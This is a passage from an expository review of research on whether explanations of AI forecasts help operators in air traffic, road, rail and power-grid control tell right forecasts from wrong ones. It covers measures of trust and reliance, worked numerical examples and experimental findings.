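# Explained AI forecasts and operator trust in transport and infrastructure control

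## Operators, AI forecasts and the measurement of trust

Air traffic, motorways, railways and power grids depend on operators, who watch the system in real time and step in before something goes wrong. They include air traffic controllers, rail dispatchers, motorway radio room staff and engineers in grid control centres. Operators now also watch predictions made by artificial intelligence, for example that a flight will leave twenty minutes late or that a power line will overload this afternoon. The screen may also show an explanation, which is extra information about why the system made the prediction. Designers add explanations in the hope that operators will trust the good predictions and catch the bad ones. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on what researchers measure.

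### The operator's work

UK air traffic control divides the airspace into sectors. One controller directs the aircraft inside a sector, while a planner agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will cross the boundary. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed this work in two operations rooms and interviewed the controllers. Controllers use shortcuts and leave things unsaid with colleagues they know well, but spell out their intentions to someone newly qualified. Controllers qualify for particular sectors and must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Software warns them when aircraft are on course to come too close to each other, but they are trained never to base a decision on a tool's output alone.

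Motorway work is more improvised. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (Cercola, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes radio-room operators at the Italian company Autostrade per l'Italia, who work long shifts with a 600-page manual whose procedures often do not fit the event they are handling. After a crash, they weigh traffic and weather while coordinating emergency services, police and maintenance crews, and two operators may handle similar crashes differently. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (2026) notes that operators can receive incident tickets, crash narratives, camera pictures, messages from connected vehicles and field reports all within a short time.

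Rail dispatchers and grid engineers spend more of their effort anticipating problems than reacting to them. In a dense timetable, a small delay to one train quickly spreads to the trains behind it and to others it interacts with, so a dispatcher who waits for the knock-on delays has already lost most of the options. On a power grid, one congested line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that grid operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, largely by running simulations by hand and drawing on experience. The framework, which researchers wrote together with grid, rail and air operators, finds that decisions in all three domains involve several conflicting goals, a very large set of possible actions, and little time.

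Psychologists call this kind of work supervisory control. The system mostly runs by itself, and the person starts, monitors and adjusts it. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* that a supervisor is outside the inner control loop, sometimes briefly and sometimes for much longer, and so has to judge a situation he or she did not bring about.

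Human operators still carry the final responsibility for safety in air traffic control. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a grid assistant that produces suggestions in under three seconds but also leaves the decision to a person, explicitly so that someone remains accountable. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a controller who receives an AI recommendation can accept it, override it, change its details, check with a pilot or supervisor, switch the function off for a while, or pass the problem to technical support.

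### Forecasts and advisories

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and an advisory is a proposal, usually based on a forecast, for what the operator should do. The two often appear on the same screen and are easy to confuse.

In air traffic control, a warning that two aircraft will pass too close is a forecast, and a new route for one of them is an advisory. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, showed controllers such advisories. In one, flight RYR448 turns at two marked points and clears the other aircraft by 7.2 nautical miles. On the road, the tool that Cercola and colleagues built from thousands of past incident reports forecasts the time until the road is clear and the probability of a further event, such as heavy traffic. Its advisory is a sequence of actions, such as calling the police and closing a lane.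 On the railway, *Deep Learning to Identify the Spatio-Temporal Cascading Effects of Train Delays* (2025) presents a forecast of how a delay will spread from train to train, while the routing options in Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System are advisories. In power grids, the forecast might be that a line will be congested at some point in the next 24 hours. GridOptions, a tool in use in a transmission operator's control room, responds to such forecasts with alternative plans for relieving the line, each with its advantages and drawbacks.

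The distinction between forecasts and advisories matters for measuring trust because researchers can check a forecast against what happens. If a flight leaves 40 minutes late, a forecast of a 20-minute delay was wrong (given some agreed tolerance), and researchers can judge whether the operator was right to believe it. There is no such test for an advisory, because there may be several safe ways to separate two aircraft, and a controller who rejects one sound proposal for another has made no mistake. Even forecasts become hard to score once people act on them. If a controller turns an aircraft because of a conflict warning, nobody finds out whether the conflict would have occurred. Experimenters avoid this problem by using recorded or simulated cases with known answers.

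### What an explanation looks like

Feature attribution is an explanation that lists the inputs behind a forecast and how far each one moved it. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a system predicts the departure delay of one flight. Across all flights its average forecast is 8 minutes. For this flight the attribution shows plus 9 minutes for a late inbound aircraft, plus 5 for congestion on the taxiways and minus 2 for light wind:

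$$8 + 9 + 5 - 2 = 20$$

The forecast is 20 minutes, and the parts add up to it exactly. Behind each part there is a calculation that the display does not show. SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, borrows it from the theory of cooperative games. It adds the inputs to the model one after another, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes. Say that the late inbound aircraft adds 8 minutes when it enters before the taxiway congestion and 10 when it enters after it, because a late aircraft hits the worst of the queue. The average is 9. By the same token the congestion adds 4 or 6, and gets 5. (LIME, another common tool, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around the single case. DALEX is a software package that offers several such methods.)

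An operator reading the list would naturally subtract 9 from 20 and conclude that the delay would be 11 minutes with a normally punctual inbound aircraft, but in this example the model would give 10. More important, the attribution describes only the model, not conditions at the airfield. If the feed is stale and the inbound aircraft landed on time ten minutes ago, the display will still show plus 9 and the total will still be 20.

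In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested the SHAP attributions in their system, which flags cyberattacks on drones. They replaced up to five of the highest-ranked inputs with other realistic values and recorded how far the model's predicted probability fell. A large fall shows that the attribution is faithful, meaning that the listed inputs drive the model's prediction, but even a faithful attribution can accompany a wrong alert.

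An attribution for one case is a local explanation, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a global example from railways, in which a model predicts that passengers are more likely to choose express trains for longer journeys. Engineers use global explanations to check a model before it goes into service, but a dispatcher dealing with one late train mostly needs a local explanation.

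Another form of explanation, the heat map, uses colour to show where something matters, such as the parts of a photograph that led to its classification. In air traffic control the term can mean something different. Cartocci and colleagues overlaid the radar picture with all the routes, good and bad, that their algorithm had considered, so that a controller could see that one aircraft was free to stay on course while two others had to turn left. Their comparison display showed only the chosen solution, with the orders to give and the closest distance between the aircraft. Most experiments in this field include a comparison like this, called a black-box condition, in which the AI's output comes without an explanation.

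A text explanation gives the reasons in a sentence, such as "The flight will be 20 minutes late, mainly because its inbound aircraft is late and the taxiways are busy." A storyboard uses a series of pictures to show, for instance, where two aircraft are now and where they will be at the first turn and at their closest point. A contrastive explanation compares the forecast with an alternative, such as the delay if the inbound aircraft were on time, or identifies the smallest change in the data that would have produced a different alert. Nguyen and colleagues offered attribution and contrastive explanations together with a what-if panel, where people could change an input and see how the forecast changed. They presented the same material both as a dashboard and as a conversation with a language model that put the results into prose.

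Cartocci and colleagues distinguish all of these from transparency, a term they use only for systems whose inner workings a person can inspect directly, such as a short list of rules. Some studies of "transparency", however, test what others would call explanations.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

John Lee and Katrina See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and most later work adopts this definition. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes the user's trust from the trustworthiness of the system. Designers often blur the two, but people do trust untrustworthy systems.

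Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator accepts, changes or rejects the system's output. It usually rises with trust, but not always. A dispatcher may accept a proposal from a tool they distrust because there is no time to work out another, and a controller may overrule a tool they trust when a case looks odd. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and Neville Moray reported in 1994 that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

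Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how accurate the system is. Trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants is overtrust, and accepting wrong output as a result is over-reliance. Automation bias, a narrower term, is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available information. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces automation bias to early studies of computer decision aids, whose users followed the advice even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. The review also cites a train accident in Baltimore to which operators' undertrust of their control systems contributed.

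Most discussions of "calibrated trust" do not distinguish calibration from resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows differences in what the automation can do. Applied to single forecasts, resolution means trusting the right ones more than the wrong ones. If a system is right in 85 forecasts out of 100, an operator who gives every forecast 85 per cent credence is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and is no help when one of the 15 wrong forecasts comes up. Resolution is the more valuable of the two for an operator whose job is to catch errors.

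Resolution is not always achievable. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish between random and systematic errors. If a system's errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to follow the system always if it is more accurate than you on average, and never if it is not. If the errors do follow a pattern, such as a delay forecast that fails whenever the inbound feed is stale, a person can learn to recognise the bad cases, and person and system together can outperform either alone. Explanations can therefore help only where errors are at least partly systematic.

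The controllers Procter and Rouncefield observed seem to aim for resolution. They learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases require checking a tool, and when in doubt they compare it with another tool. Visser and colleagues would say that these controllers both trust and distrust their tools. Some psychologists treat trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so a person can expect a system to be useful while watching for its failures, but there is still little empirical evidence for that separation.

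### Questionnaires, behaviour and the body

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the existing measures into self-report, behaviour and physiology.

Most studies measure trust by self-report, using questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Questionnaires are cheap, and they are the only method that measures the attitude directly. However, people usually complete them after the task, so memory and the outcome affect the answers, and the questionnaires do not record rapid changes in trust during the task.

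Trust ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with how often they followed the AI's advice at r = 0.425, which means the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed it. Higher trust ratings after an explanation are therefore rather weak evidence of what operators will do.

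Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not show whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their system more also judged their trust to be better matched to its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). People who overtrust a system would also report both high trust and good calibration. Rehman acknowledges that calibration is a relation between trust and the system's performance, so nobody can establish it without performance data.

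Behavioural measures of trust are based on people's choices. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right. For example, an agreement fraction of 90 per cent is excellent if the other 10 per cent of decisions are the cases the AI got wrong, but alarming if they are not. Researchers also record how long a decision takes and how readily people hand a task to the system.

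Eye tracking and measures of brain activity may show what happens before an operator makes a choice. Eye tracking shows whether the operator looked at the radar data or only at the recommendation, which bears directly on automation bias. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Such measures can detect differences that behaviour conceals. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people may accept the same advice even though one believes in the system and the other doubts it. The measures run continuously, but they usually need special equipment, and it is hard to infer trust from their signals. Lower skin conductance, for instance, goes with higher trust in some studies, but also with lower mental load and less arousal. Cartocci and colleagues used EEG mainly to measure controllers' workload, which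 is useful to know but different from trust. A display can reduce workload because people have stopped checking the information behind it.

### Two ratios and 200 forecasts

To find out whether people can tell right forecasts from wrong ones, an experimenter needs to know what they would have decided alone. Participants therefore usually judge each case unaided, then see the AI's output, with or without an explanation, and may revise their judgement. With two possible answers per case, the first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these cannot show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. They calculate two ratios from the remaining four.

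Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often a person who started out wrong adopts right advice:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was wrong, the AI right, and the person switched}}{\text{all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often a person who started out right resists wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was right, the AI wrong, and the person held firm}}{\text{all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

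Both measures run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad can score high on both.

An invented example shows why both measures are needed. An operator judges 200 yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a queue will form on a stretch of road within the hour. In 40 cases the operator is wrong at first and the AI is right. In 30 the operator is right at first and the AI is wrong. In the other 130 both are right, and the operator's answer doesn't change. Without an explanation, the operator switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 40 cases and keeps their own answer in 21 of the 30. With an explanation, the operator switches in 32 of the 40 and keeps their own answer in 12 of the 30.

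| Operator at first | AI | Cases | Correct at the end, no explanation | Correct at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 21 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| All cases | | 200 | 171 | 174 |

Correct final decisions rise from 171 to 174, but the operator also accepts 18 wrong forecasts instead of 9. RAIR rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and RSR falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The operator now switches in 50 of the 70 disagreements, up from 29, but is no better at telling good forecasts from bad. Switching more often still produces more correct decisions because the AI happens to be right in more of the disagreements than it is wrong.

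A stricter test of average performance would not reveal the problem. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Here the operator alone gets 160 right, the AI alone gets 170, and the two together with the explanation get 174, so the reliance counts as appropriate.

Whether the explanation helped overall depends on how serious each kind of error is. It prevented 12 cases in which the operator would have rejected a correct forecast, but added 9 in which the operator abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong forecast. The explanation did net harm if an error of the second kind does more than 1.33 times (12 divided by 9) as much harm as one of the first. The two may be about equally harmful when the forecast concerns road queues, but the second is far worse when a controller has spotted a conflict and dismisses it because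 of a wrong "no conflict" forecast.

The drone study by Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in real people. Fifty-seven participants each audited 20 intrusion alerts. The AI was right about 14 of them and wrong about 6. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw the dashboard and a third saw the conversational version.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
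| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both explanations improved accuracy, but the conversational group scored barely above the 0.70 that a participant would have got by agreeing with every alert (14 out of 20). When people in that group started with a correct judgement and the alert was wrong, they abandoned their judgement almost nine times in ten. The trust ratings did not reflect this, as they were nearly identical for the two explained versions, at 4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the dashboard. The study is small, with six wrong alerts per person and wide variation between people. The participants had experience with AI, but they worked through past incidents without the pressure of a live control room, and the size of the effect could easily be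 different with professional operators. Other experiments find less harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved reliance overall, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) as without them (40.0 per cent).

There is little evidence that could settle the matter for operators. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Sixteen of them reported the accuracy of final decisions, only nine reported relative self-reliance, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Air traffic control systems log every action a controller takes, which is enough to compute how often controllers follow a recommendation but not to show what they would have decided without it. The two-step method records that decision by making people commit to their own view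 before they see the forecast. In daily work, however, the forecast is often on the screen before the operator has formed a view, so people tested with this method may well resist wrong forecasts better than operators on shift do.

Average accuracy does not show whether an explanation hides errors, because an operator could make the same gain of three correct decisions while catching either more or fewer of the system's mistakes. Only a separate count of the wrong forecasts can distinguish these cases.

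## How an explanation can help or mislead a person judging a forecast

An operator who sees only "delay 20 minutes" can accept the forecast, reject it or work out the delay from scratch. If the screen also shows reasons, the operator can compare what the system used with their own knowledge. The main argument for putting explanations in control rooms is that they allow this comparison, and it depends on the operator knowing something the system does not.

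### Checking the reasons

In the earlier example of an invented flight, the forecast includes 9 minutes for a late inbound aircraft. A controller who can see that aircraft parked at its gate knows that the input is wrong. If the tower is about to close a runway for an inspection and none of the listed reasons concerns runways, the controller can suspect that the model has not accounted for the closure. Such omissions are harder to spot than errors because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. The reasons can also show that a case is outside the system's competence, as when a queue forecast rests mainly on normal Tuesday traffic and this Tuesday is a public holiday.

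A US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned this idea into a design model. It sorts the information that an automated system, or "agent", should display into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
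- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain those projections are.

In Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a person perceives what is going on (level 1), understands it (level 2) and projects it forward (level 3). A forecast belongs to level 3, and most explanations belong to level 2.

A later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives a military example of an operator using an explanation to check a plan. A planning system lists the three constraints it considered. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, and tells the system to ignore it. Without the explanation, the operator would not have realised that a better plan was available.

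The experiments in that review give the model mixed support. College students supervising simulated unmanned vehicles were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the display covered all three levels. But each display added a level to the one before, and the fullest also showed the system's uncertainty, so the improvement may not have come from the reasons. In a replication, the fuller displays again improved decisions but slowed them.

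In another experiment, on routing a convoy, participants followed a suggested detour less complacently when the system gave a short reason for it ("Dense Fog ahead") than when it gave none. Adding the age of the information ("1 hour") cancelled this benefit and raised reported trust, perhaps because participants did not know how to interpret an hour-old report. In a second experiment, where participants could already see information about both routes, the reasons helped little, and people prone to complacency did worse when given them.

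### What trust rests on

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes three kinds of information that people base their trust on. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. Someone who lacks one kind infers it from the others.

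An explanation describes the process behind a forecast, and operators are likely to use it to infer performance, or how well the system forecasts. This inference is reasonable but weak. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, compare process to a recipe and performance to carrying it out, and even a good recipe fails with stale ingredients. They also note that people commonly assume a new machine is perfect until they see it make mistakes. A dispatcher in the first week of using a delay forecaster has no record of its accuracy to weigh against its explanations, so sensible-looking reasons have the most influence during that period.

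Lee and See describe three ways people come to trust automation. They weigh evidence (the analytic route), rely on categories and reputation (the analogical route), and respond to feelings (the affective route). Lee and See argue that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. Concrete, well-organised detail therefore raises trust even when it has no bearing on what the system can do. In one study they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", partly by showing how the automation has performed in the past and how that performance depends on the situation. A list of the factors behind today's forecast does not give operators this information.

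### Reasons that persuade

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US defence research agency DARPA by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, accepts that explanations are partly meant to persuade. It adds that persuasion should come only from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safeguards surround it. However, explanations may also persuade people who understand none of this. In Rehman's survey, people who felt they understood their AI system also trusted it more (standardised coefficient 0.39), but the survey did not test their actual understanding.

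One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of showing an explanation, whatever it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no highlights. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. The AI was far better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them follow it would have improved their scores. If the AI were less accurate, deferring to it in the same way would do harm, and in several experiments people accepted wrong advice more readily when it came with an explanation.

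An explanation also directs the operator's attention. Suppose a system forecasts a motorway queue and gives roadworks at the next exit as the reason. The operator checks the camera at the exit, sees slow traffic and accepts the forecast without considering that a lorry might have broken down further back. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that much over-reliance arises in this way. People under time pressure can keep only a few possibilities in mind, and an early explanation strengthens one of them before they have thought of the others. They then look for evidence that fits it. This can happen even when the operator doesn't trust the system too much, and to an observer the checking looks careful.

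This is still a theory, drawn mostly from research on memory and diagnosis. It implies that operators will consider fewer alternatives when an explanation gives only reasons supporting the forecast, and more when it names the strongest alternative and the evidence that would decide between the two. A confidence percentage alone gives operators no alternative to consider.

Even a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong forecast, as with the stale feed in the flight example, and can lead an operator to trust that forecast too much. Research on explanations uses "verify" for two different checks. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a claim about a model is verifiable if its audience has an acceptable way to establish that it describes the model's behaviour correctly. An engineer needs that check, but an operator needs to know whether the flight will be late. A perfect account of the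 model may not help with that, particularly if the listed factors have little operational relevance, as air traffic controllers have complained. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) warns that plausible but unfaithful or untrue explanations invite overtrust where the stakes are highest.

### How far a plausible reason should move belief

Suppose that a system's forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, and that the operator sees each forecast and its reasons but not the data behind them. Let *a* be the share of right forecasts that come with plausible reasons, and *b* the share of wrong forecasts that do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a forecast with plausible reasons is right:

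$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{0.8a}{0.8a + 0.2b}$$

If 80 per cent of forecasts are right, and plausible reasons accompany 90 per cent of right forecasts and 90 per cent of wrong ones, the probability that a forecast with a plausible reason is right is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 80 per cent. The explanation is uninformative, and the operator should believe the forecast as much as before. If plausible reasons still accompany 90 per cent of right forecasts but only 45 per cent of wrong ones, the probability rises to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.09), or 89 per cent. Implausible reasons then accompany 10 per cent of right forecasts and 55 per cent of wrong ones, so a forecast with an implausible reason has a 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.11), or 42 per cent, probability of being right, and the operator should believe it less.

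An operator who takes uninformative explanations for informative ones will be 89 per cent confident in forecasts that are only 80 per cent likely to be right. The extra nine points can be enough to stop the operator checking. Suppose a check always reveals whether a forecast is right, and missing a wrong forecast is as bad as having to make seven checks. Leaving a forecast unchecked then makes sense only if it is more than six-sevenths (about 86 per cent) likely to be right. The results for 1,000 forecasts, 200 of them wrong, are as follows, with each missed wrong forecast counted as seven checks in the total.

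| Situation | Forecasts checked | Errors caught | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Informative explanation | 190 | 110 | 90 | 820 |
| Uninformative explanation, taken for informative | 100 | 20 | 180 | 1,360 |
| Informative explanation, operator notices half the implausible reasons | 95 | 55 | 145 | 1,110 |

With informative explanations, the operator checks only the 190 forecasts whose reasons look wrong, and catches more than half of the errors by checking less than a fifth of the forecasts. An operator misled by uninformative explanations does worse than they would have with no explanations. They check 100 forecasts and catch 20 errors, as many as they would by picking 100 forecasts at random.

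So an explanation can help a person spot errors only if its content differs between right and wrong forecasts, meaning that *b* is smaller than *a* in the formula. If a delay forecaster lists weather, congestion and the inbound aircraft in much the same proportions every day, its lists cannot help a person spot errors, no matter how faithful they are.

The operator must also be able to tell plausible reasons from implausible ones, which takes knowledge and time. The last row of the table covers an operator who is too busy, or too new to the sector, to notice more than half of the implausible reasons. When a reason seems plausible to this operator, belief rises only to 84 per cent, which is too low to justify skipping the check. An operator who skips it anyway ends up worse off than with no explanation, even though the explanation is good.

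Guo and colleagues prove a result that seems at first to rule out any benefit. A typical explanation is calculated from the model's inputs and its forecast. Someone who already has both, and who knows how often the system is right for every combination of inputs, therefore learns nothing from it:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{inputs, forecast, explanation}) = P(\text{right} \mid \text{inputs, forecast})$$

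Real operators have not read all the inputs and could not combine them perfectly if they had. The 89 and 42 per cent in the example apply to someone who has seen only the forecast and its reasons. The theorem still shows that any benefit from an explanation must come from helping people use information that they have missed or cannot process. This fits the convoy experiments, where reasons were most useful to participants who had little other information about the routes.

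### Making the answer cheaper to verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Like Schemmer and colleagues, they judge improvement by whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

Their central example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person who doubts it has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems of this kind, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. A list of influential factors does not help in this way, because it describes how the AI reached its answer, and the person must still judge the answer unaided. The AI may reach a wrong answer for a credible reason. If it reaches a correct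 answer for a bad reason, the person may reject the answer or, at best, have to solve the problem again.

Fok and Weld compared 29 decision tasks from published studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together outperformed either alone. The combination did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's confidence without an explanation worked as well. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. The five tasks that allowed verification were mostly question answering, plus one maze, and none was a forecast.

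*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the maze study, a series of five experiments with 731 online participants. It proposes that people weigh, often without realising it, the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. The AI was wrong in a fifth of the mazes, and whenever it was wrong its highlighted path went through a wall, so *b* in the formula above was zero for anyone who checked the path. Yet the highlighted path reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. In the small ones, solving the maze took hardly more effort than checking the path. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones. Even an explanation that reveals every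 error is therefore not enough if people do not think checking it is worth the effort.

Operators can verify some outputs more easily than others. Nobody can verify a forecast 20-minute delay before the flight leaves. A forecast conflict between two aircraft is easier to check, because the controller can extend both tracks on the display and see where they meet. A forecast of "no conflict" is harder to check than a forecast conflict, since the controller would have to rule out every pair of aircraft. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where one valid path proves there is a way out but one invalid path doesn't prove there is none. Advisories are often more like mazes than forecasts are, because a proposed route can be quick to check even if it is slow to devise.

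There are good objections to the claim that only verification helps. Guo and colleagues point out that information can improve a decision without revealing the answer. A warning that the system is unreliable in fog helps the operator decide when to rely on other information, although it doesn't verify any forecast. The implausible reason in the Bayesian example works in a similar way. It leaves a 42 per cent chance that the forecast is right, so the operator still can't tell whether to trust it, but it helps the operator choose what to check next. Fok and Weld allow for partial verification and accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But if everything that helps counts as some degree of verification, their theory is hard to refute.

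Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and concede that faithful explanations may, over time, teach people what a system can and cannot do. A rail dispatcher may use the same forecaster for years, long enough to learn that its forecasts go wrong whenever the explanation lists a certain factor first. Most experiments last about an hour, which is too short to show whether dispatchers do learn this.

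### What experiments can test

These accounts predict different results when researchers count right and wrong forecasts separately.

| Account | Right forecasts, with explanation | Wrong forecasts, with explanation | Distinctive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators check the reasons | Accepted as often or more | Accepted less often | No benefit from random reasons, or for people who lack the knowledge to judge them |
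| Reasons persuade | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | Random reasons work almost as well as real ones, and trust ratings rise |
| Reasons narrow the search | Accepted more often | Accepted more often | Trust ratings may not change, and the effect shrinks if operators first make their own judgement |
| Operators check when it is worth the effort | Little change | Accepted less often, but only where the explanation makes checking much quicker | The benefit grows with the difficulty of the task and with the stakes |

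An explanation can persuade people or narrow what they consider, and both effects lead them to accept more forecasts, whether right or wrong. Comparing forecasts with and without explanations therefore can't show which effect occurred. To separate the two, researchers need a group that sees meaningless reasons, or one that commits to a judgement before seeing the explanation.

They also need many cases, because a single accepted error is weak evidence that an operator relied on the system inappropriately. Fok and Weld object to calling reliance inappropriate merely because the forecast turned out wrong. If two situations look identical and the system gives the same forecast for both, one forecast may turn out right and the other wrong by chance, and an operator who accepted both made no mistake in either case.

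Workload may matter more than any of these factors in a control room. A controller needs time to check an explanation but can be persuaded by it at a glance. The same display could therefore help a controller on a quiet night shift and mislead the same person in the morning peak, and an experiment that averaged the two might find no effect.

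## General experiments on explained AI advice

Most experiments on explained AI advice use tasks that people can learn in a few minutes, such as pricing flats or solving picture puzzles. Participants are usually students or online workers, and occasionally professionals from other fields. Researchers like these tasks because they can control how often the AI errs. The results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what the explanations let people check.

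### Early results, 2003 to 2021

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked university students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had told them why it might err. The explanation, that shading in the landscape can take a roughly human shape, was true but did not include how often the detector failed. Students who received it trusted the detector more and relied on it more, including when its record did not justify this.

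In a series of experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple pricing formula. Some saw only its price forecast, while others also saw every feature and its weight in the formula. Seeing a formula with few features helped people predict what price it would give, but they did not follow its forecasts more closely. For a few odd flats, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the forecast was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected these large errors less than people who could not. The researchers suspect information overload, since the weights gave participants more to read when they needed to notice the odd flat.

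In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that each could in principle correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted words or written reasons. AI help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

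*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with chatbots. A written explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources, which let readers compare the answer with something outside the AI, increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

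### A trial with time-series forecasts

Grid engineers and motorway operators often have to judge whether a quantity will cross a limit in the coming hours or days. For a master's thesis at Aalto University, *Should a machine be trusted?*, Jenytin (2021) gave 258 online workers a similar task. They used 28 days of hospital data from an unnamed US state to forecast whether intensive-care bed use would exceed a threshold in the next seven days. They then saw an AI's forecast and could change their answer. Each person did this ten times, and the AI was right six times.

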